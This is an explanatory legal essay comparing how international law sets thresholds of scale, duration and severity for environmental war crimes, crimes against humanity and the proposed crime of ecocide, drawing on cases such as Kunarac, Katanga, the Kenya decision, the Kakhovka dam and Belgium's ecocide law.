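The committee also applied the test oddly. The Protocol covers damage that an attacker intends or should expect, but the committee mostly considered the damage that had been discovered. It asked what NATO knew about the chemicals stored at its targets, and whether NATO could have used less harmful methods, only when it turned to the ordinary balance between damage and military advantage, and it had no answers.

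The committee also did not say how large an area would count as widespread. The ICRC observes that it referred only to UNEP's finding about the Balkans as a whole, which is a far more demanding standard than several hundred square kilometres. Karen Hulme, a legal scholar whom the ICRC cites, thinks the damage was widespread because it included pollution of the Danube and the air above Yugoslavia.

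The committee also lacked data because it concentrated on incidents with civilian deaths. It asked NATO about all other incidents in which three or more civilians appeared to have died. It found very little usable information about attacks that had hurt nobody. The two strikes on the Pancevo petrochemical complex, one of UNEP's four sites, caused no reported civilian casualties. An inquiry that begins with a list of deaths will learn less about such places, and about any other harm that kills few people.

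The ordinary proportionality test did not lead to a case either. The committee found no concrete guidance on how much environmental damage is excessive, and it read the word "clearly" in the Rome Statute as limiting the crime to obvious cases. It also cited the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark during the Second World War. A court acquitted him of wanton devastation because he had believed, perhaps wrongly, that the destruction was militarily necessary.

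Ethiopia sought compensation from the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission for lost trees and seedlings, ruined gum and resin plants, and damaged terraces from the war of 1998 to 2000. According to the ICRC, the commission found that the claims and evidence fell well below the threshold.

### The Kakhovka dam and the prosecutor's policy

The destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in June 2023 may be the strongest candidate since Kuwait for meeting all three criteria. By Jarose's figure, the affected area easily met ENMOD's measure of widespread. *Has the ICC just advanced accountability for wartime environmental damage?* (Millar, 2025) lists flooding, ruined habitats, water shortages downstream and the loss of cooling water for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

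The other two criteria are less certain. About three and a half years have passed, much longer than a season but well short of a decade. Millar notes that sustained monitoring will be needed to establish how serious some of the effects are, such as salt in the soil and the loss of species. It is also still disputed who was responsible for the destruction. Even if that were settled, a prosecutor would have to prove what the person who ordered it knew about the consequences, and that those consequences were clearly excessive compared with the military gain.

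When the ICC prosecutor's office published a draft environmental policy in December 2024, Truth Hounds urged it to explain the test's three terms. The group suggested that "widespread" should include scattered damage that adds up, and that "severe" should include irreversible harm, threats to the survival of species and the loss of essential resources such as farmland or drinking water. It did not want fixed numbers. It answered the objection that a crime needs precise limits by arguing that international criminal law already relies on undefined words such as "severe" pain, which judges interpret case by case.

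The office launched the final policy on December 4, 2025 (Sarliève and Martini, 2026, *From Policy to Practice*). Millar finds that it leaves the terms undefined, and still considers charges under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) "highly unlikely". But the policy commits the office to using satellite images, field sampling and other scientific evidence. Millar expects modelling and projections to help prosecutors show, while harm is still unfolding, that it was foreseeable. That could solve part of the problem the NATO committee had in 2000, when it was too early to measure the long-term effects.

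The policy also covers environmental damage as part of other crimes, including unlawful attacks on civilian objects, persecution and forcible displacement. Those charges don't require proof that the damage was widespread, long-term and severe. They seem more promising for Kakhovka, just as property rules were for the United States in 1991.

No public ICC charge under the environmental provision has followed. h.ua's *Україна закликала виконати всі ордери МКС щодо російських посадовників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of November 3, reports six warrants against Russian officials, two for the deportation of children and four for missile strikes on energy infrastructure. The Environmental Law Institute notes that the text of the four energy warrants is secret, so they may mention environmental damage without charging it as a separate crime.

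Ukraine is conducting its own investigation of the Kakhovka dam's destruction. In June 2026 its prosecutors said that they planned to name suspects or file an indictment by the end of the year, and that 20 specialists were still working on an expert study (УНН, *Подозрения по делу о подрыве Каховской ГЭС могут объявить до конца года*, 2026). The prosecutors have already charged two Russian generals with ecocide under national law over damage to a different dam, on the Oskil river (Kazak, Kopytsia and Puhach, *Beyond Defining Ecocide*, 2026).

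### Is the bar too high?

Critics have long argued that the threshold is too high to be useful. The ICRC's reply, that an absolute ban must be reserved for extreme damage, is a good one. Governments will agree to a ban that no military advantage can override only if it covers very few acts. With a lower threshold, the ban would probably have had exceptions or fewer ratifications.

This reply explains why the bar is high but not why it is vague. The drafters could have required damage to last ten years, or thirty, and still kept the ban absolute. Their uncertainty about ecosystems was a fair reason for caution in the 1970s, but it left commanders unsure whether damage had to last two years or twenty to break the rule.

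The reply also doesn't work for the war crime, which isn't absolute. The ICRC justifies the threshold on the ground that the rule doesn't weigh damage against military advantage, but the Rome Statute adopted the threshold and added that weighing. A criminal court has its own reasons to be careful. However, the requirements of knowledge and clear excess already protect the accused, so a lower threshold for the damage would have been easier to defend. Obregón Gieseken and Murphy (2023), in *The protection of the natural environment under international humanitarian law*, cite scholars who want to amend the article, partly because it puts environmental concerns second to military ones.

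Another defence is that the ban deters violations, so a lack of them would be a sign of success. Marja Lehto, who studied the subject for the UN's International Law Commission, wrote in March 2022 that the rule had proved effective since the Gulf War in preventing the kind of catastrophic damage it was meant to prevent. This is possible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the same wars without the rule. She also wrote this more than a year before the Kakhovka dam was destroyed.

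American military records, which Biggerstaff and Schmitt describe, give the claim limited support. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the environmental articles to have no significant military impact. The only American method of warfare they thought Article 35 might ban was the use of Agent Orange, the herbicide sprayed in Vietnam, which the United States had already given up. By 1985 they were warning that the article could considerably affect naval warfare, because sinking oil tankers or ships carrying chemicals might cause damage that met all three criteria. So at least one major military took the ban seriously enough to work out which of its own attacks might violate it, even though its government had not ratified the treaty.

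## Crimes against humanity: scale or pattern of an attack

Judges have convicted people of crimes against humanity many times, so the threshold for these crimes is much better tested than the thresholds for environmental damage in war. Article 7 of the Rome Statute covers acts such as murder, deportation and imprisonment when they form part of "a widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". "Widespread" refers to the scale of the attack and "systematic" to its organisation, and either is enough. The "systematic" option makes this partly a pattern test, based on how acts are organised and repeated rather than on the size of one event.

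Article 7 of the Rome Statute sets no minimum area, duration or number of victims for a "widespread or systematic" attack. But its second paragraph requires the attack to involve multiple acts and follow the policy of a state or an organisation. Lawyers disagree about how far this requirement still allows an attack to qualify by being only widespread or only systematic, and about which groups count as organisations.

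### The acts and the attack

Article 7 has two levels. The lower one is a list of eleven kinds of act, and only two of them, murder and extermination, necessarily involve killing. The other nine are:

- enslavement;
- deportation or forcible transfer;
- imprisonment that breaks fundamental rules of international law;
- torture;
- rape and other grave sexual violence;
- persecution;
- enforced disappearance;
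- apartheid;
- other inhumane acts that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury, including injury to mental health.

A campaign that kills nobody can therefore be a crime against humanity. Persecution is the act closest to a non-lethal catastrophe, because it means severely and intentionally depriving people of fundamental rights on account of their group identity. However, the persecution must be connected with another act on the list or another crime that the ICC can try. A government that took the vote away from an ethnic minority, and did nothing else to it, would probably not meet this requirement.

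The upper level is the attack, which need not be military. In 2002 the ICTY's appeals judges said it includes any mistreatment of civilians. The UN tribunal for Rwanda had gone further in 1998, when it convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a mayor during the genocide. According to the 2019 commentary of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, the tribunal's judges thought an attack could be entirely non-violent and gave imposing apartheid as an example. ICC judges were perhaps more cautious in their 2014 trial judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, where they described an attack as involving "any form of violence".

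Civilians must also be the main target. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose Congolese militia fought in the Central African Republic, the ICC's pre-trial judges noted that his soldiers attacked people in their houses and courtyards. At one place the soldiers found none of the rebels they claimed to be chasing. The trial judges later listed factors that help show who the target was, including the methods of the attack, the number and status of the victims, and how far the attackers tried to follow the laws of war.

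This requirement excludes accidents and side effects of any size. If a factory carelessly poisons a million people, its owners have not directed an attack against them. Additional Protocol I is broader in this respect because it also covers environmental damage that an army did not intend but should have expected.

### Counting victims and recognising a pattern

ENMOD measures "widespread" by area, but in Article 7 the word mostly refers to a large number of victims. An attack over a large territory can qualify, but the ICTY accepted that an attack in a small area could too if it hit many civilians. An expert panel on ecocide later borrowed this idea by including harm to "a large number of human beings" in its definition of "widespread".

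The Commission confirms that no set figure counts as a large number. In its decision authorising an investigation in Kenya, the ICC (2010) described the assessment as neither purely numerical nor purely geographical. The numbers in decided cases tend to be far above any plausible minimum, so they help little with borderline ones. In Bemba's case, the pre-trial judges relied on evidence of thousands of rapes, mass graves and attacks in many places. Hager-DeMyer's *Situation in the Republic of Kenya* reports that the violence there caused an estimated 1,000 deaths and displaced hundreds of thousands of people.

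In the Kunarac case, the ICTY appeals judges ruled that whether an attack is widespread or systematic depends on the population under attack, so a court must first identify that population. It can then consider the consequences for those people, the number of victims, the nature of the acts, any part that officials played and any pattern in the crimes. For example, if soldiers expel 3,000 people, the attack looks widespread if those were nearly all the members of a minority in one valley, but it would be harder to prove widespread if they were scattered among ten million.

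Kunarac also shows how a court can avoid counting. Dragoljub Kunarac, Radomir Kovač and Zoran Vuković took part in a campaign to rid the Bosnian town of Foča of its non-Serb inhabitants in 1992 and 1993. Their side held Muslim women in detention centres, where men repeatedly raped them, according to the ICTY (2002) summary of the appeal. The judges agreed that the attack was systematic, so they did not have to decide whether it was also widespread.

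The meaning of "systematic" has become less demanding over time.

| Case | What makes an attack systematic |
|---|---|
| Akayesu, 1998 | thorough organisation, a regular pattern, a common policy, and substantial public or private resources |
| Blaškić, 2000 (ICTY trial) | a political objective or plan, linked crimes on a large scale or without pause, significant resources, and the involvement of high-level authorities |
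| Kunarac, 2002 (appeal) | organised violence that is unlikely to have happened at random, often visible as regular repetition of similar crimes |

Under the two earlier versions, a prosecutor must prove a good deal about the leadership. The version in Kunarac is closer to a statistical inference. If similar crimes keep happening in similar ways, chance is an unlikely explanation. ICC judges have mostly used the Kunarac wording. When they confirmed charges against Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander, they cited a recurring method that included roadblocks and landmines. In the case of Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, they relied on advance preparations, coordination and a clear pattern in the violence.

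Neither "widespread" nor "systematic" refers to how long the harm lasts. If an army deported a whole city in a weekend, a prosecutor would not need to show that the people stayed away for a season or for thirty years. The attack's duration can still help as evidence, since a pattern is easier to see over several months than over two days.

### How one act can be enough

Only the attack has to be widespread or systematic. A single act by the accused can be a crime against humanity if it belongs to such an attack, and the ICTY appeals judges divided the required link into two parts. The act must be part of the attack by its nature or consequences, and the accused must know about the attack and know that the act belongs to it. (The judges also accepted someone who knowingly took the risk that it did.)

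A police officer who unlawfully jails one journalist for a year commits, on its own, an ordinary crime or an abuse of power. If the interior ministry has jailed 400 journalists in the same way and the officer knows it, the jailing is part of a crime against humanity, even though this journalist's year in prison is no harsher.

The officer's motive makes no difference, so someone who joins in to settle a private grudge is as guilty as someone who believes in the campaign. Neither has to know the campaign's details to be guilty. An act can be part of the attack even if it happens before or after the main violence, or somewhere else. It falls outside the attack only when it is so remote that nobody could reasonably call it part of the attack. To decide this, the Kenya judges compared the nature, aims and consequences of an act with those of the other acts.

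The severity threshold applies to the whole pattern, so each event in it can be small. A harm spread across many events may not count under SB 53's single-incident limit, whereas a prosecutor relying on Article 7 needs to show many events.

Under the Kenya decision, the effect of a single inhumane act "of extraordinary magnitude" can make an attack widespread, yet Article 7(2)(a) requires "the multiple commission of acts". These are consistent if one bomb that kills 3,000 people counts as 3,000 murders, which seems the natural reading. This reading is harder to apply to a single decree that strips a million people of their rights, though a court could probably count each person's loss separately too.

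### Is the "or" real?

At the Rome conference in 1998, several governments, including India, Britain, France, Russia, Egypt and Japan, wanted the definition to require an attack that was both widespread and systematic. They worried that if the text said "or", a spontaneous wave of unrelated crimes would count as a crime against humanity merely because there were so many. The compromise kept the "or" in the first paragraph of Article 7 and put the policy requirement into the definition of an attack in the second.

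The result is a mixed test. It always requires a policy, and then either scale or a pattern. Three invented cases show what difference that makes:

- After an earthquake, thousands of people with no connection to one another rob and rape survivors. The violence is widespread, but nobody has a policy, so it falls outside Article 7.
- A government uses the radio to urge citizens to drive out a minority, and mobs do so all over the country, in different ways and at different times. This is widespread and follows a policy, though it may not be systematic.
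- A secret police force abducts thirty union leaders over two years, always by the same method. This is systematic and follows a policy, though thirty victims may be too few to be widespread.

If the second and third cases both qualify, an attack can be either widespread or systematic and need not be both. An early ICC decision put that in doubt. In 2008 the pre-trial judges in Katanga's case wrote that the policy requirement meant even a very large attack must be "thoroughly organised and follow a regular pattern". Organisation and a regular pattern are two of the features that made an attack systematic in Akayesu. On this reading a widespread attack would always have to be more or less systematic as well, which is what the governments that lost the argument in Rome had wanted.

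The trial judges in Katanga resolved the problem in 2014. They said that "policy" cannot mean the same as "systematic", because the "or" in "widespread or systematic" would then have no purpose. A systematic attack requires a high level of organisation and a pattern of conduct, whereas a policy requires only that a state or organisation meant to attack civilians. The policy can be informal and vague, it can change as events unfold, and judges can infer it from repeated acts, preparations or the mobilisation of a group. The judges who confirmed the charges against Gbagbo that year also distinguished the two, but accepted that the same evidence may help to prove both.

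Because of that overlap, the policy requirement is harder to meet in some cases than in others. A prosecutor who has proved a pattern has usually proved most of what is needed to show a policy, while one who can show only a huge number of victims still has to prove that somebody wanted the attack. Scale is still an alternative to pattern, but it is harder to rely on than the word "or" suggests.

Inaction is even harder to treat as a policy. The ICC's Elements of Crimes require a state or organisation to "actively promote or encourage" the attack. Deliberately doing nothing can count in exceptional circumstances, if the aim is to encourage the attack, but judges may not infer a policy from inaction alone. A government that knows about a vast harm but, through laziness or lack of money, fails to stop it has no policy in this sense.

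Gbagbo's trial shows that the requirement can decide a case. The violence after the 2010 election in Côte d'Ivoire killed about 3,000 people, but in 2019 the trial judges acquitted Gbagbo by a majority, partly because the prosecution had not shown that the alleged patterns of violence revealed a policy of attacking civilians. Bemba was acquitted on appeal in 2018 for reasons concerning his responsibility as a commander and the scope of the charges, so his acquittal does little to undermine the court's reading of "widespread".

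Other courts have not required a policy. The ICTY appeals judges held in Kunarac that customary law did not require a policy or plan, although one could be useful as evidence. Some scholars have criticised that finding, and earlier judgments had indicated that a policy was required. The French version of the Rwanda tribunal's statute joined "widespread" and "systematic" with "and", but the Akayesu judges dismissed this as a translation error because customary law required only one of them. A prosecutor at the ICTY could therefore rely on proof of scale or pattern alone, while one at the ICC must also prove a policy.

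There is a good argument for the policy requirement. In the ICTY's first trial judgment, against Duško Tadić, the judges explained that crimes against humanity shock the world because they come from a deliberate attempt to target civilians and are not the random acts of individuals. Without some such requirement, the killings in a country with a high murder rate might count as a crime against humanity. But the words "widespread" and "directed against" alone could exclude most of those cases. Judges already read "widespread" as leaving out isolated acts by people who are not part of a broader effort. The policy requirement mainly adds the need for a body that prosecutors can identify as having wanted the attack.

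### Which groups count as an organisation

Kenya's election in December 2007 set off two months of violence. In March 2010 the ICC judges sorted some of the incidents into three groups: attacks by people associated with the Orange Democratic Movement on supposed supporters of its rival, the Party of National Unity; revenge attacks by the groups that had suffered first; and violence by the police. According to one set of statistics before the court, the police were responsible for about 37.5% of the killings. Because the police were agents of the state, there was no need to establish what sort of organisation they belonged to. For much of the rest, the case depended on whether loose networks of politicians, businessmen and gangs could count as an "organization".

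Two of the three judges decided that they could. They rejected the view that only state-like bodies qualify, and proposed to ask instead whether a group is capable of acts "which infringe on basic human values". They also listed six considerations, none of them essential:

- whether the group has a responsible command or an established hierarchy;
- whether it has the means to carry out a widespread or systematic attack;
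- whether it controls part of a state's territory;
- whether crime against civilians is one of its main purposes;
- whether it expresses an intention to attack civilians, openly or by implication;
- whether it belongs to a larger group that meets some or all of these conditions.

Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented, rejecting the "basic human values" criterion (Hansen, 2011). He thought an organisation must have some of the characteristics of a state, such as a common purpose over a prolonged period, a command structure, the power to discipline its members, and the means to attack civilians on a large scale. In a further dissent (ICC, 2011), he repeated that judges must draw a line between international crimes and ordinary ones. He had no doubt that the crimes in Kenya were serious, but considered them a matter for Kenya's own courts.

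Uhuru Kenyatta, later Kenya's president, made a similar argument in his defence. The prosecutor alleged that he had worked with the Mungiki, a violent Kikuyu group, and helped keep the police out of its way. Kenyatta answered that the Mungiki was a criminal street gang and nothing like a state, according to Quimbee's *Prosecutor v. Muthaura, Kenyatta, and Ali*. The judges confirmed the charges in 2012, with Kaul dissenting again, but the prosecutor withdrew them in 2014 for lack of evidence. None of the cases over the election violence ended in a conviction, so no trial judgment in those cases settled the point.

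The majority's criterion is hard to defend as a filter, because even two brothers with a machine gun are capable of infringing basic human values. The second of the six considerations is better but nearly circular, since any group that has carried out a widespread attack has shown that it had the means. Under that test, the "organizational" requirement excludes almost no attack that already counts as "widespread". Kaul's version excludes more, and it fits a common explanation of why these crimes are international, which is that when a state or a state-like organization attacks civilians, there may be no police force left to protect them.

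Yet Kaul's line can give the wrong result when a state fails to protect people. Some reports before the court described Kenyan police collaborating with attackers or deliberately standing by. A gang with that kind of help can carry out an attack without territory or a bureaucracy of its own. The phrase "State or organizational policy" in Article 7 would also be a strange way to refer only to states and state-like organisations. In 1991 the Commission had written that people organised in criminal gangs might commit crimes of this kind.

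The trial judges in Katanga took a middle position in 2014. They required a group to have enough resources to bring about the attack and structures efficient enough to coordinate it, but they did not require it to resemble a state. This seems the best of the three approaches because it depends on evidence of how a group actually works, so it would cover a well-run militia but not a crowd.

The court can still prosecute members of private and semi-official groups. In March 2025 ICC judges issued an arrest warrant for Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, over killings that began when he was a city mayor. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the killings followed an organisational policy while he headed the Davao Death Squad and a state policy while he was president. They described the attack as both widespread and systematic because it lasted for years and apparently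 killed thousands. A warrant requires much less proof than a conviction. In October 2025 trial judges convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a leader of the Janjaweed militia in Darfur, of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed in 2003 and 2004. That militia fought alongside Sudan's government, so the case did not depend on whether a private group can have a policy.

### The proposed convention

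Genocide and torture have their own treaties, but crimes against humanity do not. In 2019 the International Law Commission proposed a draft that would oblige states to prevent these crimes and punish them in their own courts. To keep the law uniform, the Commission copied the Rome definition almost word for word, including "widespread or systematic" and the policy requirement. ABILA, the American branch of the International Law Association, notes that the Commission never considered the merits of the proposals to add crimes, or of most other suggested changes to the definition.

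The UN General Assembly agreed in December 2024 to negotiate a treaty on crimes against humanity, and a preparatory committee met in January 2026. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* describes a mostly supportive meeting, with procedural resistance led by Russia and some calls to depart from the Rome definition "in fundamental ways". Governments had until April 30 to propose amendments, and Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, counted 64 filings. The definition drew more amendments than any other provision, and nearly all would add acts, such as forced marriage, the slave trade, gender apartheid and starvation. Very few challenged the draft's structure.

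Raman thinks that governments were willing to add to the list because additions pose little risk to them. The convention would have no court of its own, so a longer list mostly increases the powers of each state's own prosecutors, whereas a monitoring committee could question the state itself. Only two filings designed such a committee. The limited dispute over "widespread or systematic" may therefore not mean that governments are satisfied with the threshold. They may instead see little danger in a definition that outsiders cannot enforce. The procedure also favours the existing text, because delegations have to argue for changes one provision at a time.

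One proposal raised in January would delete the rule that persecution must be connected with another crime. This would matter more for non-lethal harm than a longer list of acts. The rule is slightly stricter in the Commission's draft than in the Rome Statute, because the connection must be with another listed act, and a war crime is not enough. Without the rule, severely depriving a group of its rights could be a crime against humanity by itself, if it was part of a widespread or systematic attack and followed a policy.

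*In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) reports that more than 80 states spoke when the General Assembly's legal committee debated the subject on October 12 and 13, 2026. The preparatory committee meets again from April 12 to 15, 2027. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* lists three weeks of negotiations on the treaty itself in 2028 and three more in 2029.

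## Ecocide: the 2021 expert definition and the laws that followed

Ecocide is severe destruction of the environment. The biologist Arthur Galston coined the word in 1970 to condemn the American use of herbicides in Vietnam, and campaigners have since tried to make ecocide an international crime. The Rome Statute explicitly protects the environment only in wars between states. If a company knowingly poisons a river in peacetime, the ICC can prosecute its managers only if their conduct also amounts to another crime on the court's list.

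In late 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, asked twelve lawyers to draft a definition of ecocide that governments could add to the Rome Statute. Philippe Sands, a London barrister and professor, and Dior Fall Sow, a former prosecutor from Senegal, chaired the panel. It agreed on a text in June 2021 and explained its choices in the foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021). The panel chose a mixed test, in which damage must be severe and either widespread or long-term.

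Legislators have since copied much of this wording. But Belgium and the European Union require damage to be serious, widespread and lasting, and both dropped the word "wanton", which would have allowed prosecutions over lawful projects.

### What the panel proposed

Under the panel's definition, a person commits ecocide through an "unlawful or wanton" act, knowing there is a "substantial likelihood" that it will cause severe environmental damage that is widespread or long-term. The panel defined most of these terms.

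| Term | Meaning in the panel's text |
|---|---|
| Severe | very serious harm, disruption or adverse change to any part of the environment, including grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources |
| Widespread | reaching beyond a limited area, crossing a national border, or affecting a whole ecosystem, a whole species or a large number of people |
| Long-term | irreversible, or too great for nature to repair within a reasonable time |
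| Wanton | showing reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits |

The damage does not have to occur, because the offence, like the environmental war crime, consists of creating the danger. The panel also took "acts" to include failures to act and multiple acts whose effects add up. A factory manager who approves a small toxic discharge every night for ten years could therefore commit ecocide, even though no single discharge would be enough.

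### Between "or" and "and"

The panel rejected two existing ways of joining the three adjectives. It considered ENMOD's "or" too low a threshold, because damage that isn't severe could then count as ecocide. But it considered the "and" in Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute too high, because that would exclude severe damage that lasts for generations in one place, or that covers a huge area and then recovers.

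The mixed test was the least controversial part of the definition. Winter (2023), in *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism*, reports that panel member Christina Voigt defended it by saying that a fully cumulative test suits war but is too demanding in peacetime. Armies can hardly fight without damaging the environment, whereas a mining company usually has more choice. Winter criticises most of the text but reports that other scholars generally welcomed the mixed test.

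Because the harm must be severe, the threshold for severity matters most, and the panel left it somewhat unclear. In its commentary, the panel quotes the ENMOD meaning of "severe", which includes "serious or significant" harm, and calls this sufficient, but the definition itself requires "very serious" harm. A court would presumably follow the definition, but a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each find support in the panel's document. The only deliberate change the panel explained was replacing ENMOD's "other assets" with "cultural" resources, mainly with indigenous peoples in mind.

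### Area, borders, species or people

The panel considered measuring "widespread" in square kilometres, as ENMOD's negotiators had done, but decided against it for two reasons. A threshold of hundreds or thousands of square kilometres would exclude damage that harms thousands of people in a single city, and some climate systems have no boundaries to measure.

The panel replaced ENMOD's area figure with alternative tests, so damage can be widespread if it crosses national borders, or if a whole species or a large number of people suffers it. Suppose a mine poisons a mountain lake of two square kilometres, the only home of a species of fish. The area is far below ENMOD's figure, but the damage is widespread under the panel's text because the whole species suffers it. If the mine instead poisoned the drinking water of a crowded town, the number of people harmed could be enough. The panel took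 the test based on numbers of people from the ICC's reading of "widespread" in crimes against humanity, and the test based on borders from the rule that states must prevent significant harm to their neighbours.

Some of these alternatives are very easy to meet. Pollution in a stream one metre wide is "widespread" if the stream crosses a border, and damage to a single pond can qualify because a pond can be an entire ecosystem. The definition relies on the "severe" requirement to exclude such cases when the damage is small.

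The panel also objected to fixed time periods. It thought ENMOD's season was probably too short, the decades suggested for Additional Protocol I were potentially too long, and both were somewhat arbitrary. Its own test depends on whether the environment can recover naturally within a reasonable time. A burned grassland that regrows in two years has probably done so, while a drained peat bog that needs centuries has not. Because the text refers to *natural* recovery, a polluter apparently could not escape this test by showing that engineers were able to clean up the site in six months.

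A prosecutor could bring a case before the reasonable period had passed, because it would be enough that the accused knew the damage was likely to be irreversible or very slow to heal. Scientific forecasts would therefore be central to the trial.

### Why severe damage was not enough

The damage test alone would have made some ordinary public works criminal. A government that builds a railway through an old forest may know that the damage will be severe and long-term. The panel accepted that housing and transport links can cause such damage and still be legitimate, so it added a second threshold requiring the act to be unlawful or wanton.

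"Unlawful" covers acts that break national or international law. The panel considered limiting it to international law but found few absolute prohibitions there, since treaties leave most environmental protection to national legislation. The legal scholar Darryl Robinson has pointed out that even the treaty ban on illegal traffic in hazardous waste largely depends on whether a state has issued a permit.

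The panel included "wanton" to cover acts that no law forbids. If a government has authorised a project that will destroy a wetland for a trivial gain, a prosecutor could still bring a case by showing that the accused recklessly disregarded clearly excessive damage. The panel modelled this balancing test on the environmental war crime, replacing military advantage with social and economic benefits.

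### The Nam Theun 2 dam

ICC Forum's *Why the IEPs Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work*, a legal comment, makes the most detailed case that the definition is too vague. It applies the definition to the Nam Theun 2 hydropower dam in Laos, which dates from 2010. The dam's capacity of 1,070 megawatts was 42% of the country's total when it was built. Its supporters expected it to reduce poverty and give resettled villagers better homes. But it also flooded forests, displaced more than 6,000 indigenous people, reduced aquatic life and worsened water quality. The comment argues that reasonable people could disagree about whether the dam meets each of the definition's thresholds.

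On "severe", the comment asks whether a court should concentrate on the fish, the river, the forest or the loss of ancestral land. A court would not have to choose, because the definition covers harm to "any element" of the environment and one very serious harm would be enough. But the comment is right that the text has no measure of "very serious", and that biologists and villagers might judge it differently.

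For "widespread", it discusses how far the effects must travel. Riverbanks eroded at villages far from the dam, and changes in fish migration may matter hundreds of kilometres away. The same damage might seem more extensive in a small island state than in a vast country. The definition gives more than one way to show that harm is widespread, which helps the prosecutor, who could rely on the number of people affected. The panel's example of egregious harm involved "thousands of people", and in this case more than 6,000 were displaced.

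The comment questions which recovery time should define "long-term", since fish may recover in years and forests in decades. It cites research finding that tropical forests take 25 to 60 years to regain their full range of plant species and up to a century to regain their mass. It adds that hardly anything in nature is strictly irreversible, so "irreversible" should cover only permanent changes such as extinction. These points matter more for a logged forest than for one under a reservoir, which cannot regrow while the water remains.

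The dam therefore has a fair chance of meeting the damage test, and the hardest question is whether building it was wanton. No common unit exists for comparing electricity with a lost river valley. The people who gain are often not the people who lose, and the definition has no rule for whose benefits count most. A finance ministry, a foreign investor and a displaced fisherman could honestly reach different answers. Military advantage is also hard to weigh, but according to the comment it usually concerns one attack with an identifiable commander, while a dam may take years of decisions by governments, banks and builders.

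This uncertainty is a serious defect in a criminal law, especially at the ICC, where judges must resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour. The comment also predicts that the uncertainty will affect poorer countries most, since they are building more dams, mines and roads, and notes that most of the court's defendants so far have come from Africa.

The ICC Forum comment agrees with the panel that fixed numbers, such as a minimum area in square kilometres, would exclude some grave cases, such as the collapse of a small but vital habitat. It proposes removing "wanton" from the definition and adding a list of acts, including large-scale destruction of habitats and the release of harmful quantities of pollutants, followed by a general clause for similar conduct. Judges could then compare a new case with the listed acts. The panel had considered a list but, as Voigt explained, feared that it would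 be too limiting and might seem to justify whatever it left out. A general clause addresses much of that concern, and the definition of crimes against humanity already has one.

### Knowledge and the balancing test

Within days, Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, objected to the crime's mental element in *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of "Ecocide" (That Isn't)*, published on Opinio Juris. Under the Rome Statute's general rule, knowing that something will happen means being virtually certain of it. The panel's "knowledge" of a "substantial likelihood" is a much lower standard, closer to recklessness. Heller suspected that the panel chose the stricter-sounding word because the states that drafted the Statute had overwhelmingly opposed recklessness, and he predicted that governments would notice.

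In its commentary, the panel openly explained that the usual standard would miss people who go ahead despite a high chance of disaster, and that the demanding damage test already protects everyone else. That seems right for environmental harm, where certainty is rare. Heller's alternative keeps the "substantial likelihood" standard and changes only the word "knowledge" to "awareness", so on this point he disagreed with the wording more than with the rule.

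Heller further objects that "wanton", as he reads it, requires a prosecutor to prove the accused knew both that the damage was likely and that it would be clearly excessive. He thinks the second would be nearly impossible to prove, since few executives conclude that their own project isn't worth the harm. The environmental war crime has the same difficulty. If there had to be a balancing test, Heller would ask whether a reasonable person would have known that the damage was clearly excessive, so that defendants couldn't be acquitted merely because they never considered the question.

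The objection affects only half of the second threshold, because the panel wrote "unlawful *or* wanton". A prosecutor who can show that an act broke the law does not need to weigh its benefits. This helps less if most destructive acts are legal where they happen, as Liana Minkova, a scholar whom Winter cites, believes.

### A crime against nature or against people?

Heller also thought the balancing test contradicted the idea of ecocide, because it allows someone to knowingly destroy the environment if people gain enough from the destruction. Winter goes further and argues that the whole text puts human interests first. Because "unlawful" depends on national law, each government can decide what its own companies may destroy. A government that wants investment could weaken its rules, and companies could move their dirtiest work there.

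The word "wanton" was supposed to fill that gap, but Winter expects that courts weighing benefit against harm would tend to overvalue the benefit. People can see a new housing block as soon as it opens, while the effects of draining the land beneath it may appear years later, perhaps in another country, and mostly harm plants and animals.

Winter reports that Voigt's answer was partly about fairness, since countries in the global south generally have looser environmental laws and a crime that ignored national law would tighten the rules most for them. The panel also wanted a text that governments would accept. Robinson defended the balancing on practical grounds, because growing food damages the environment on a vast scale and everyone needs to eat. Winter replies that poorer countries often suffer most from the damage. Pacific island states, for example, produce less than 1.3% of the mismanaged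 plastic in the oceans but receive a great deal of the pollution.

Robinson argues more convincingly that some balancing is necessary. Without a second threshold, the crime would cover many farms, railways and dams, and prosecutors would do the balancing privately by deciding whom to charge. Winter is more persuasive about the drawbacks of compromise. He predicted that the text would be too weak for governments that wanted a strong crime and too strong for those that did not. Several legislatures have since narrowed the definition, which fits the second half of his prediction but gives no reason to think that they would have accepted a bolder one.

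### How Belgium narrowed the text

Belgium has the clearest record of how the definition changes in a legislature. Daniel Bertram traces the successive drafts in *Ecocide à la Bruxelloise* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). A bill by the green politician Samuel Cogolati in December 2021 translated the panel's text directly. The government's experts kept "unlawful or wanton" and the likelihood standard, but required deliberate conduct and damage that was severe, widespread *and* long-term. Ministers then removed "wanton" and required the offender to know that the act causes such damage. The Council of State, which reviews draft laws, objected that the environment is mostly a matter for Belgium's three regions. The government then limited the crime to breaches of federal law or of international instruments that bind the federal authorities, and to acts located outside Belgium.

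Bertram expects the knowledge requirement to make convictions nearly impossible and considers the limit to federal matters perhaps the most damaging change. Federal matters include radioactive waste and the Belgian part of the North Sea. A chemical company that illegally poisons a river in Wallonia has probably broken regional rather than federal law, so the crime of ecocide would not apply.

Belgium also changed the offence from creating danger to causing damage. Article 94 of its new penal code requires the act to cause the harm, so a reckless act that happens not to cause that harm is not ecocide.

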